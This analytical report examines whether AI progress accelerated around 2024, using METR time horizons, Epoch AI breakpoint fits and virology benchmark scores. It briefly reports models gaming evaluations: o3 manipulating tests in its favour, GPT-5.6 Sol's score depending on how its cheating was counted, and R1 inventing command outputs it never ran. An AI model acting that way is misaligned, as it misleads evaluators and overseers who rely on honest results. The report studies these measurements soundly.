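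DeepSeek's own results showed a much bigger gap on programming contests. R1 beat V3 by 30 percentage points on LiveCodeBench and by 38 on problems from Codeforces, a contest website. Its lead was only 7 points on SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real bugs in open-source software, and 3 points on Aider Polyglot, a code-editing test. Depending on the measure, the gap between the two models equals anywhere from half a month of progress (METR's 76 tasks) to a year (the ECI). The later time-horizon data that Epoch AI used, with 18 minutes for V3 and 27 for R1, give about four months.

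### Why contest skill didn't carry over

In a programming contest, a model thinks through a self-contained problem and writes one program, but in METR's tasks it must run commands, read the results and change course when something fails. R1 was bad at this. In its chain of thought, it sometimes wrote a command and then invented the output without running anything. It sometimes returned no command, or several when it was told to return one. When its code failed, it kept trying to repair it, though METR thought starting again would have worked better. METR speculated that basic training for agent work (acting through many steps with tools) could raise R1's abilities considerably.

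V3 had similar problems. METR saw it repeat the same failed action many times and concluded that DeepSeek had probably trained it as a chatbot rather than an agent. Its weakness wasn't due to a lack of knowledge. METR checked whether V3 had memorised the GPQA science questions by giving it rephrased versions and 18 unpublished questions from the benchmark's creators. It did about as well on the rephrased questions as on the originals, and around 10% better on the unpublished ones.

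The evaluators had also put limited effort into elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. Less than a week of adjustments noticeably improved R1 on practice tasks, so more work would probably have helped. R1 had no built-in way to call tools, so it typed its commands as marked blocks of text, and the harness ran only the first block in each reply. The harness also deleted R1's earlier chains of thought from the record R1 saw at each step, which improved the practice results but kept R1 from building on its earlier reasoning. Slow text generation was a less likely cause, because R1 split its time on RE-Bench between thinking and running commands much as other models did.

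The lack of agent training is the most convincing explanation, since both models showed the same weakness. The comparison therefore shows that long thinking adds very little to a model that can't yet act well, but not how much it would add to one that can. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini attributes their large gains over earlier o-series models on hacking exercises to better tool use and an ability to make use of long runs, both of which R1 lacked.

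Training V3 partly on outputs from an early version of R1 may also have narrowed the gap, but it would have done the same on contest problems, where R1 was still far ahead.

### A strong competitor that answered directly

R1 did slightly better than o1-preview on METR's 76 tasks and much worse than the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Comparing numbers from different METR publications could make R1 look better than the October Sonnet, because Kwa and colleagues measured its time horizon at 29 minutes on their 170 tasks, while R1's was 35 minutes on the 76 tasks. Horizons from different task sets aren't comparable, even when the same organisation measured them within the same month.

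The next table uses results from Kwa and colleagues on a shared set of tasks. The first column of scores covers 97 software tasks, most of which take people longer than four minutes. The second shows how often a model matched the average score of experts who spent about eight hours on an RE-Bench problem.

| Model | Release | Software tasks | RE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 30% | 0% |
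| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June version | June 2024 | 38% | 5% |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 44% | 2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October version | October 2024 | 46% | 11% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 54% | 7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 58% | 4% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 65% | 40% |

On the software tasks, o1-preview scored 14 points higher than GPT-4o but only 6 higher than the June Sonnet, and the October Sonnet then passed it. Scores rise at every step, with no leap at o1-preview. The only leap is o3's on RE-Bench, which came seven months after reasoning models arrived and is based on just seven problems.

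METR also tested three of these models on six real tasks from its own codebase, and the code's maintainers graded the results as if a colleague had submitted them. GPT-4o averaged 6%, the October Sonnet 24% and o1 29%, with the latter two earning all their marks on the same two tasks. The sample is tiny, but the larger gap is again between GPT-4o and the October Sonnet, neither of which was a reasoning model.

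Anthropic didn't market the October Sonnet as a reasoning model, but may have trained it with the kind of reinforcement learning that Kwa and colleagues suspect is behind the growth since 2024. They don't say which models were trained this way. The October Sonnet's persistence would fit such training. While repairing a Python file, it put code in the wrong place, failed several times to patch it, then rewrote the whole file successfully. In a similar exercise, GPT-4 Turbo introduced an error with a misplaced backslash and eventually gave up. But better data or a larger pretraining run could also make a model more persistent, so this is weak evidence about how Anthropic trained the October Sonnet.

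If the October Sonnet did have such training, reinforcement learning explains more of the gain in autonomy than o1's small lead suggests, and Epoch AI's split between reasoning and other models assigns some of that gain to the wrong trend line. If it didn't, ordinary improvements to a model that answers directly raised autonomy as much as o1-preview's long chains of thought did. Either way, a developer could reach the frontier of late 2024 without long chains of thought.

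The October Sonnet competes less well with o1 on SWE-bench Verified, where Kwa and colleagues computed horizons of 17 minutes for the October Sonnet and 51 for o1. On METR's own tasks the figures were 29 and 39. Allowing for the six to eight weeks between the releases, o1 is about nine months ahead of the October Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified and about one month ahead on METR's tasks. Kwa and colleagues warn that SWE-bench Verified's time estimates are probably too short for the easiest tasks, which makes weaker models look worse than they are.

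*WeirdML Time Horizons* shows an even bigger lead for a reasoning model. It gives o1-preview a horizon of 6.2 hours on WeirdML's machine-learning tasks and the June Sonnet 1.9 hours, and their margins of error don't overlap. Language models guessed the human times behind these figures, so the hours mean little, but the ratio between the models is more trustworthy. WeirdML limits attempts and provides no tools, which makes it closer to a contest than to METR's tasks. After o1-preview, the horizon took 14 months to reach 22 hours, which is less than two doublings, so o1-preview looks more like a jump in the trend than a change in its slope.

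### How far ahead o3 was

To compare its old and new testing software, METR ran GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 on the same 228 tasks. With the new software, their 50% horizons were 5, 57 and 119 minutes. The formula for months of progress can measure o3's lead over either of the other two models.

OpenAI released o3 338 days after GPT-4o. At one doubling every 196 days, the horizon would have doubled 1.72 times. It actually doubled log2(119/5) = 4.57 times. The extra 2.85 doublings would take 558 days at that rate, or about 18 months.

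Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out 51 days before o3, and at the trend rate the time horizon would have grown by 0.26 doublings in that period. It actually grew by log2(119/57) = 1.06 doublings. The extra 0.80 doublings equal 157 days of trend growth, so this comparison puts o3 about 5 months ahead of the trend.

| Comparison model | Its horizon in minutes (interval) | o3's horizon in minutes (interval) | o3's lead in months | Rough range for the lead |
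|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 (3 to 10) | 119 (73 to 201) | 18 | 11 to 26 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 57 (30 to 101) | 119 (73 to 201) | 5 | −2 to 13 |

The ranges in the last column treat METR's intervals as 95% intervals and assume that the errors for the two models in each row are independent. The ranges are probably too wide, because the models' errors are correlated. Even with these ranges, o3 was almost certainly far ahead of a trend line through GPT-4o, but its lead over a line through Claude 3.7 Sonnet could be noise. Rounding also affects the estimates, since a GPT-4o horizon of 4.5 or 5.5 minutes instead of 5 would change o3's lead over the GPT-4o line by about a month.

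The 13-month difference between the two answers is Claude 3.7 Sonnet's lead over GPT-4o. That lead shouldn't be attributed to o3, but estimates of the effect of reasoning models should take it into account, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet is also a reasoning model. Comparing o3 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet measures how much one reasoning model improved on another within two months, while comparing it with GPT-4o includes everything that changed in eleven months, such as better tool use and new base models.

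GPT-4o was also an unusually weak starting point for autonomy. Anthropic released the June Sonnet five weeks later, and its horizon on METR's original tasks was 18 minutes, against 9 for GPT-4o. By the same formula, it was five months ahead of a line through GPT-4o, even though it was not a reasoning model. GPT-4o is a reasonable baseline for measuring how much OpenAI's own models improved, but a government tracking how quickly the most capable systems are advancing should start from the best model that any company had released.

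The October Sonnet is probably the best baseline for measuring the effect of reasoning models, because before o1 it was the strongest model on METR's tasks that answered without reasoning first. On METR's original tasks, its time horizon was 29 minutes and o3's was 94. The two models were released 176 days apart, so o3 is again about five months ahead of the trend. This estimate would be too low if Anthropic had already used similar reinforcement learning on the October Sonnet.

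The tasks and testing software also change the size of o3's lead, though in METR's matched runs they matter less than the comparison model.

| Tasks and testing software | o3's lead from GPT-4o (months) | o3's lead from Claude 3.7 Sonnet (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Original tasks, Vivaria | 10.5 | 3.1 |
| Original tasks, Inspect | 12.7 | 0.9 |
| New tasks, Vivaria | 16.4 | 5.1 |
| New tasks, Inspect | 18.3 | 5.2 |

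In every row, the lead is 7 to 13 months longer when measured from GPT-4o than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Within each column, changing the tasks and software moves the lead by at most 8 months. On the original tasks, switching from Vivaria, METR's older software, to Inspect lowered o3's horizon but not Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. That change alone removed most of o3's three-month lead.

The leads also depend on the date used for o3. OpenAI announced the model in December 2024 but didn't release it until almost four months later. Counting from the announcement would add almost four months to every lead in the table, although the version METR tested in April may have differed from the one OpenAI showed in December.

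Comparing two reasoning models can produce a negative lead. In November 2025 METR estimated a horizon of 162 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with an interval of 75 to 350, and called it an on-trend improvement over GPT-5. GPT-5's horizon was 137 minutes three and a half months earlier, so the formula puts the newer model about two months behind the trend. Both descriptions are reasonable because the interval is so wide.

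### METR's first test of o3

METR published its first evaluation of o3 and o4-mini on 16 April 2025, the day OpenAI released them. According to the discussion under *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini*, o3 had a time horizon of about an hour and a half, against 54 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR had updated some of its tasks since testing Claude, so to compare models on the same version, it reran Claude for this comparison and ran o3 on the older tasks for the chart of the long-run trend. The result is close to the first row of the table above, about three months ahead of a line through Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

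TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test the company's newest AI models* quotes METR as writing that it had tested o3 in a relatively short time with simple harnesses and expected more elicitation to raise o3's scores. METR also reported that o3 tended to manipulate tests in its own favour. Limited elicitation would make o3's measured horizon too low, while any cheating the evaluators missed would make it too high. A brief manual check of R1's RE-Bench runs had found no cheating.

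The April evaluation showed o3 doing worse than other models on RE-Bench, which puzzled readers because o3 had just set the record for time horizon. A commenter under *Why does METR score o3 as effective for such a long time* pointed out that the RE-Bench result came from five tasks and the time-horizon result from almost 200. Another guessed that OpenAI's training tasks were more like METR's general software tasks than like RE-Bench. But in the current version of Kwa and colleagues' paper, o3 matches the experts on 40% of its RE-Bench attempts and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on only 4%. The two RE-Bench results use different scoring, and either could be misleading because they cover so few problems.

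In the April discussion, a commenter predicted that horizons would keep doubling every three to four months on well-defined tasks, where companies can use reinforcement learning, but only every seven months on more realistic work. Kwa and colleagues had looked for a similar split. They rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as limited resources or mistakes that a model can't undo. Models did worse on messier tasks, but on tasks of under an hour their success rate rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 whether the tasks were messy or not. This is only limited evidence against the prediction, because a program can score every task in the set. None of the tasks had more than 8 of the 16 kinds of messiness, while Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would have at least 9.

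### Equal tokens, equal actions or equal cost

A reader of the April evaluation noticed that METR seemed to have allowed o3 and o4-mini 16 million tokens per attempt but Claude 3.7 Sonnet only 2 million. A METR employee replied that METR had chosen 2 million as "high enough to not be a bottleneck", because models stopped improving long before they reached it. The employee therefore didn't expect a larger budget to help Claude much, but conceded that the limit might be out of date.

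Kwa and colleagues' data support the first part of this reply. Every model they studied did better with more tokens, but most stopped improving far below the token limit. Their analysis left out o3 and o4-mini, the two models with the larger budget, so it can't show how much of o3's lead came from the extra tokens. METR now checks after each set of runs that the model had enough tokens, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

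Even if every model had the same budget, which one did better could depend on whether that budget was set in tokens, actions or money. Suppose a model that answers directly writes 1,000 tokens for each command and a reasoning model writes 8,000, ignoring the earlier text that both have to reread. With 2 million tokens, the first model can run 2,000 commands and the second only 250. If a task takes 400 commands, the reasoning model fails however capable it is. With 16 million tokens, the reasoning model can also run 2,000 commands, but at the same price per token it costs eight times as much.

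R1 shows how much it can matter whether a budget is set in tokens or money. It wrote long, rambling chains of thought and couldn't limit them even when told its budget was running out. METR's harness increased its token use further because, like o1's, it had the model write and score six candidates for every command it carried out. METR still put R1's price at between a fifth and a twenty-eighth of the price of the closed models it had caught up with. An evaluator who gave every model the same amount of money could have let R1 try each task many more times.

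The choice depends on what the evaluator wants to know. To find out what a well-funded attacker could do, the evaluator should keep raising the budget until the score stops improving, even if some models get far more tokens than others. Budgets can often rise a lot before a run costs as much as human work, since more than 80% of the successful runs in Kwa and colleagues' study cost less than a tenth of what a human would have cost. To find out whether progress sped up, the evaluator should test old and new models the same way. Otherwise, part of the measured speed-up comes from more generous testing.

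Harnesses cause the same problem. Most models in Kwa and colleagues' study used one basic harness, but o1-preview and o1 had their own because they seemed to struggle with using tools and acting as agents. The researchers spent two to three weeks of an engineer's time on o1 and about as much on the June Sonnet, but made at most minor changes for the others, including GPT-4o. The harness in METR's series changed at the model where a break would begin. This may have exaggerated the step from GPT-4o to o1. It is less likely to explain the later growth, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 reached longer horizons without comparable effort.

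Extra effort on a weak agent is fair in itself, because an attacker would also write a better harness if the standard one worked badly, and a test without that effort would underestimate the danger. But the older models should have received the same effort, and METR can no longer give it to all of them because companies have withdrawn some of them.

### Open-weight models after R1

When METR tested V3, it judged open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to be about six months behind the best closed models, a much shorter lag than before. It put R1 about seven months behind. METR added Alibaba's Qwen models to its time-horizon series in June 2025, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b in August, and Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in November.

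A comment under *How far behind are open models* gives METR's 50% horizon for Kimi K2 Thinking as 58 minutes. That is about the same as the 56 minutes Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released nine months earlier, reached on the original tasks. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which METR added on the same day as the Kimi model, has a horizon of 162 minutes. The gap is 1.5 doublings, which take nine or ten months at the long-run pace. Open-weight models had therefore not closed the distance since R1 and may have fallen slightly further behind.

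Progress among open-weight models doesn't show a break either. The horizon rose from 27 minutes for R1 in January 2025 to 58 minutes for the Kimi model in November. That is 1.1 doublings in about ten months, slower than METR's long-run trend. These are only two models with wide margins of error, and open-weight scores also depend on the company that hosts the model. METR needs a host that runs the model correctly and reliably and doesn't record METR's private tasks. It discarded about 3% of R1's runs because of unstable hosting.

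As of May 2026, METR's log of additions lists no open-weight model after Kimi K2 Thinking. Closed models' time horizons grew from a few hours to at least 16 hours over that period, but METR's data can't show whether those of open-weight models also grew.

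## How the answer depends on the time window

The choice of starting date affects a fitted trend, just as the choice of comparison model affects a single measured gain. In January 2026, METR fitted its Time Horizon 1.1 series from three starting dates, and the longest doubling time it got was more than twice the shortest.

### Three starting dates

A horizon that doubles every D days grows by a factor of 2^(365/D) per year. Each forecast in the table starts from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025, the last point in METR's January series, and runs for 12 months. METR published intervals for only some of the fits.

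| Models released since | Doubling time, original tasks (days) | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 (days) | Growth per year on Time Horizon 1.1 | Forecast after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 (162 to 223) | 196 | 3.6× | 19 hours |
| 2023 | 165 (129 to 211) | 131 (107 to 161) | 6.9× (4.8 to 10.6) | 37 hours (26 to 57) |
| 2024 | 109 | 89 | 17× | 93 hours |

The highest forecast is 4.8 times the lowest after one year and would be 23 times the lowest after two. The one-year gap equals 2.3 doublings, which would take about 15 months at the long-run pace.

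The doubling time since 2023 also depends on the tasks. The new set gives 131 days, which is just inside the interval from the original set. The difference is still probably larger than chance alone would produce because, as METR points out, that interval covers the variation expected from an entirely new set of tasks, and the two sets share most of theirs.

Much of the difference between trends with different starting dates comes from a stall in 2023. On the new tasks, GPT-4's horizon barely changed between its March and November versions. A line from the March version to Claude Opus 4.5 gives a doubling time of 151 days. Starting from the November version leaves out those eight flat months and shortens the doubling time to 116 days, a 30% faster trend.

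The starting date affects the doubling time more than most of the errors that critics have looked for in METR's data. Starting in 2024 instead of 2023 shortens the doubling time by 32%. METR treats the average time of the people who completed a task as an exact measure of its length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for failed attempts, for averages based on few people, and for tasks that nobody completed. Counting the failed attempts raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%, but no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time.

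ErnestScribbler couldn't test for one bias that would change the slope of the trend line. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, its time estimates for those tasks would be too short. Recent models' horizons would then be too low, and the true doubling time would be shorter than METR's estimate.

### How a piecewise fit finds a breakpoint

Anyone who picks a starting date by eye can pick the one that suits their argument. A piecewise fit estimates the date from the data instead. The usual formula is

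y = a + bt + c × max(0, t − τ)

Here y is the score, t is the release date and τ is the breakpoint. The slope is b before τ, where the last term is zero, and b + c after it. The two parts of the line meet at τ, so the formula allows a change of slope but no jump.

Epoch AI fitted a trend line with one change of slope to the 17 models that set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) between December 2021 and December 2025. The researchers tried 5,000 possible breakpoints, leaving out the earliest and latest tenth of the dates, and chose the one whose best-fitting line had the smallest sum of squared errors. That breakpoint was 8 April 2024, with slopes of 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after.

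A broken line always fits at least as well as a straight one, so the researchers also needed to know whether the improvement justified the extra constants. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is a common way to decide:

BIC = n ln(RSS/n) + k ln n

In this formula, n is the number of data points, RSS is the sum of squared errors, and k is the number of constants in the fit. A lower BIC is better. A closer fit reduces the first term, while each extra constant adds ln n.

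Epoch AI counted two constants for the straight line and four for the broken one. With 17 points, each constant adds 2.8 to a line's score, where lower is better, so the broken line's two extra constants add 5.7. To offset that, the break has to reduce the total squared error by at least 28%. Epoch AI's scores, 50.4 for the straight line and 47.0 for the broken one, imply a reduction of about 42%.

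Epoch AI also expressed this difference as a Bayes factor of 5.7, meaning the data are 5.7 times as probable under a broken line as under a straight one. This is moderate evidence, since someone who started out thinking a straight line four times as likely would now favour the break by only 1.4 to 1. When Epoch AI resampled the 17 models 2,000 times, the broken line had the better BIC in about 80% of the samples.

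In this analysis, Epoch AI didn't compare the broken line with a smooth curve. The formula returns a breakpoint even when progress speeds up gradually, so a precise date doesn't show that progress changed suddenly then. When Epoch AI later included smooth curves in a cross-validation, separate lines for reasoning and other models still forecast best on three of the four metrics.

### Breakpoints before o1-preview

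| Analysis | Data | Breakpoint | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | ECI records | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 (90% interval) |
| Epoch AI | METR's time horizons | October 2024 | |
| LessWrong analysis | METR's record-setting models | February or March 2024 | |
| The same analysis, resampled | METR's records with some left out at random | Late April 2024 (median) | January 2023 to mid-May 2024 (5th to 95th percentile) |

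Only one of these estimates falls after the release of o1-preview on 12 September 2024. Epoch AI's interval for the ECI ends 24 days before that release. Taken at face value, the dates suggest that something else sped up progress and that reasoning models continued the faster trend.

But a reader of the LessWrong analysis who had worked with piecewise regression warned that the location of the bend is unreliable, especially when the two slopes are similar. This may be why METR's data produced two dates for the bend, February and October 2024. Epoch AI found that METR's trend sped up by only 40%, which would shorten a doubling time of seven months to five. A change that small is hard to date from a dozen or so models.

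The ECI's bend is sharper but still hard to date. Moving the breakpoint by six months changes the fitted line by at most 3.6 points, while the margin of error on o1-preview's ECI score is 10 points wide, from 129.7 to 139.7.

The early part of the ECI series is even less certain, and the size of the apparent speed-up depends on it. From Gopher, a DeepMind model of December 2021, to the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, the record rose 9.9 points a year. If the series starts instead with GPT-3.5 in March 2022, the record rose only 4.2 points a year. The later slope of 15.5 points a year is 1.6 times the first rate and 3.7 times the second. Epoch AI advises caution with scores from before 2023, but says that its conclusions don't change substantially without them.

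### How a jump can look like an earlier bend

The formula allows no jump, so it can also date a break too early. Suppose a company releases one model every three months, starting in month 0. The first four score 0, 1, 2 and 3. The next four, released from month 12 on, use a new method and score 6, 8, 10 and 12. The new method lifts scores two points above the old trend and then doubles the slope.

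| Assumed breakpoint | Total of squared misses |
|---|---|
| None (one straight line) | 3.57 |
| Month 6 | 0.73 |
| Month 9 | 0.45 |
| Month 12 | 1.82 |

The best breakpoint is in month 8, four months before the new method appeared. The line has to start rising early to reach the higher scores, so it slightly misses the score of the last old model. Two separate lines would fit all eight scores perfectly.

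The same thing could have happened with the ECI. Epoch AI's line for reasoning models is 4.7 points above its line for other models on the day o1-preview came out, and it rises 7.6 points a year faster. The two lines meet around 30 January 2024 if extended backwards. If those lines are right, fitting a formula without a jump should give a breakpoint between January and September 2024, and Epoch AI's estimate of 8 April is in that range.

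The ECI record was already rising faster in spring 2024, so a jump in September doesn't explain all of the speed-up. The record gained 0.8 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus at the end of February 2024, then 5.8 points in the next 12 weeks. Four of those 5.8 points came from Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose margin of error runs from 125.2 to 134.0. The bottom of that range is below GPT-4's score, so the early speed-up might be mostly an error in one estimate.

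### Reinforcement learning before visible reasoning

If progress did speed up in the spring of 2024, reinforcement learning could still be the cause, because companies may have used it before they released models that wrote out long chains of thought. A reader of the LessWrong analysis pointed out that people had suspected this of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was unusually good at software work for its time. One reader thought the best match for the date was GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that DeepSeek published in 2024 and later used for R1.

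GRPO probably came too late to affect models released that spring, so this explanation works only if other companies already had similar methods. They may have, but none has published enough about its training to confirm it. According to the LessWrong analysis, two other explanations are less likely. Training on human ratings, which companies use to make chatbots helpful, dates back to at least 2022, too early to explain a change in 2024. A secret technique that permanently changed the pace would probably have leaked.

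The LessWrong author also fitted separate lines to METR's models with and without chains of thought. The author calls the fit good evidence that chains of thought caused the change, but allows that companies may have scaled up reinforcement learning at the same time. Epoch AI attaches the same uncertainty to its own split. The difference matters less to a forecaster, because a forecast based on the years before 2024 would have predicted progress that was too slow whether the faster trend began with hidden reinforcement learning in early 2024 or with o1-preview in September.

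The reanalysis by Nguyen and Fithian changes the estimates most for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. These are largely the models of 2023 and 2024, just before the proposed breakpoints, and some of their revised horizons fall outside METR's original intervals. The reanalysis also estimates each model's ability without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, those abilities almost match METR's published horizons. METR's chart may therefore be a fair picture of how ability grew, even where its figures in minutes are wrong. If so, a breakpoint in the chart is probably not just a product of converting ability into minutes.

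### METR's measurements in 2026

Models released after January 2026 are a test of the three trends. The next table extends each trend from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes. The forecasts for the two Claude models are for the day METR added each model to its tracker, so they are slightly higher than forecasts for the release dates would be.

| Model | Date | Forecast, trend since 2019 | Forecast, trend since 2023 | Forecast, trend since 2024 | Estimated horizon |
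|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 February 2026 | 7 hours | 9 hours | 11 hours | 12 hours (5 to 66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 8 May 2026 | 10 hours | 13 hours | 19 hours | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | Early September 2026 | 14 hours | 24 hours | 49 hours | About one working week |

The estimates are closest to the trend since 2024 and furthest from the trend since 2019, but each estimate has a serious weakness. The interval for Opus 4.6 includes all three forecasts. The estimate for Mythos Preview is at the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. The estimate for Astra comes from a later set of tasks and became public through press reports.

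On 3 March 2026 METR also corrected its own figures, fixing what it calls a regularization mistake, an error in the setting that keeps the fitted curves from taking extreme shapes. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) put the effect at up to 20% for recent models. Lewis later used a figure of 293 minutes for Opus 4.5, which is 8% below the January estimate. A 20% cut removes about a third of a doubling. If it applied only to the last model in the series, the doubling time since 2024 would lengthen from 89 days to about 92. The correction therefore hardly changes the trend, though it matters for claims about a single model.

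A bigger problem is that, as METR acknowledged in January, it had relatively few tasks that the newest models couldn't do. Suppose, for simplicity, that its 31 tasks of eight hours or more all take exactly eight hours and β is 0.6. A model with a 12-hour horizon would then succeed on about 18 of them and a model with a 24-hour horizon on about 22, so doubling the horizon would add only about four successes.

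Running each task several times improves the precision of METR's estimates less than one might expect, because a model tends to pass all six attempts at a task or fail all of them. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of attempts in METR's data had the same result every time, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. The number of long tasks therefore limits the precision much more than the number of attempts does.

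The series also has gaps. METR says it has limited capacity and may skip releases. In early September 2026 its tracker had no horizon for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.6 Sol, whose result had depended on how METR scored its cheating. METR's policy is to publish a horizon once it has an estimate it can stand behind. If newer models are harder to measure and therefore more likely to be missing, a trend fitted to the rest could be too fast or too slow.

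### The November update

Kinniment and colleagues published METR's next update on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, METR added tasks that should take people far longer than the original tasks, and the exponential trend continued. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information for an estimated time horizon of about a working week for models such as GPT-6 Astra, and for a doubling time of 3.6 months.

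That doubling time is about 110 days, or tenfold growth a year. It falls between METR's January figures for the periods since 2023 and since 2024, so the longer tasks didn't reveal a slowdown. Both articles compare it with a doubling time of about four months on the original chart, without giving the time window. This makes the pace look almost unchanged and hides most of the speed-up from the headline figure for 2019 to 2025, which was about seven months.

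A time horizon of 40 hours would also put Astra about ten months ahead of the trend since 2019, extended from Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 was itself about four months ahead of a line from GPT-2 on the newer tasks. Ordinary scatter could plausibly explain a lead of up to nine months, well short of the total of 13 or 14. If the press figure is right and the new tasks are comparable with the old ones, the single trend since 2019 no longer fits METR's data.

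The update also included work that requires judgment, and models did much worse on it. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. There is no earlier series to compare these results with, so nobody can yet say whether progress on such work sped up in 2024.

OpenAI's records of its own research work provide some evidence on less tidy tasks. According to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March and 46% in the company's November report. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13% to 35%. If the later figures are for October, METR's formula implies a doubling time of 2.5 to 4.5 months, with β estimated from the difference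 between the two groups of tasks.

This is about the same pace as on METR's tasks, but from a much lower level. Naam estimates that OpenAI's agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes, whereas Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon on METR's tasks was four hours. He found much slower growth, but he used the 80% horizon from June to October, while the estimate above starts in March and uses success rates below 50%. OpenAI warns that staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved, which could distort both comparisons.

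### A possible second break in October 2025

METR's finding that Anthropic's capability index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 also depends on the time window. thezvi gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025, almost all of which falls after Epoch AI's breakpoint. If both findings are right, Anthropic's progress sped up again from a pace that was already fast by earlier standards.

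Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The evaluators could share their main conclusions about risk, but much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

A break in one company's trend may also not be a break at the frontier. Naam argues that much of the acceleration in Anthropic's public models came from catching up with the leaders. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR is confident that training compute wasn't the cause, but other inputs could still be.

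OpenAI's figures show a much smaller change. Its internal version of the ECI has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the same Russian report. That is 17% faster than Epoch AI's 14 points a year since late 2024, but the two figures come from different versions of the index and cover different periods.

A second break would also make the first harder to date. If a formula allows only one breakpoint, its estimate will fall between the two real ones or at the sharper one. As data from 2026 accumulate, the estimated breakpoint could therefore move later than April 2024 without any new evidence about what happened in 2024.

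## Biology results

The metrics that suggest a break in 2024 cover general ability, mathematics and software. The evidence on biology is more limited, partly because models' scores on older tests of textbook knowledge soon stopped rising. The most useful series of results comes from the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics, published in April 2025 with the Center for AI Safety and two universities.

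### A test of laboratory troubleshooting

The test has 322 questions. Each describes a virology experiment, usually with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 experts wrote more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it, and the team discarded any that non-experts could answer with a web search. The questions cover standard methods, some of them open to misuse, but leave out the most hazardous material.

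Virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in areas they had named as their specialities. o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test, and beat 94% of the virologists when SecureBio compared it with each of them on the questions that person had answered. The Center for AI Safety's *An Expert Virology Benchmark* reports that all but one of the frontier models outscored the human experts.

The experts' score looks low partly because the marking is strict. In the format SecureBio recommends, a question lists four to ten statements, and an answer earns the mark only if it picks every correct statement and no wrong one. If a question has six statements, someone who judges each correctly 78% of the time, independently of the others, would get 0.78^6, or about 22%, of such questions right. Raising the accuracy on each statement to 87% would raise the score to 43%. So although o3's score is double the experts',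 it may make only about 40% fewer mistakes on single statements.

Another reason, according to SecureBio, is that every answer key reflects what a few virologists agreed on, and an individual expert often misses that consensus, while a model has been trained on the scattered papers, forums and patents that express it. If so, the test rewards breadth of knowledge, which comes mostly from pretraining, and reasoning training should matter less here than in maths or programming.

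### How much of the rise came before o1

SecureBio rejects the idea that reasoning models gave AI its lead over virologists. The first model to beat the median expert was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which SecureBio dates to February 2024, seven months before o1-preview. Chow, in *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*, reports scores for two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also answered directly. The June 2024 version scored 26.9%, and the October version scored 33.6%, ahead of 75% of the virologists.

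The start of the series has to come from another study, *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025). It tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 on eight biology benchmarks, running each benchmark ten times. On the text-only questions of the virology test, the best score rose more than fourfold over that period, and o3 scored twice as high as the virologists. If virologists also average about 22% on those questions, o3 scored about 44% and the best model of late 2022 scored less than 11%.

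On that estimate, the best score rose by about 33 points in total. Roughly half of that rise had happened by the June Sonnet, before any reasoning model came out, and about 70% by the October Sonnet, before o1.

The next table compares the pace in each period in points, doublings and logits (the ability units of the logistic curve). The last row uses SecureBio's test of GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model.

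| Period | Score | Points per year | Doublings per year | Logits per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 to June 2024 | 11% to 26.9% | 10 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| June to October 2024 | 26.9% to 33.6% | 20 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
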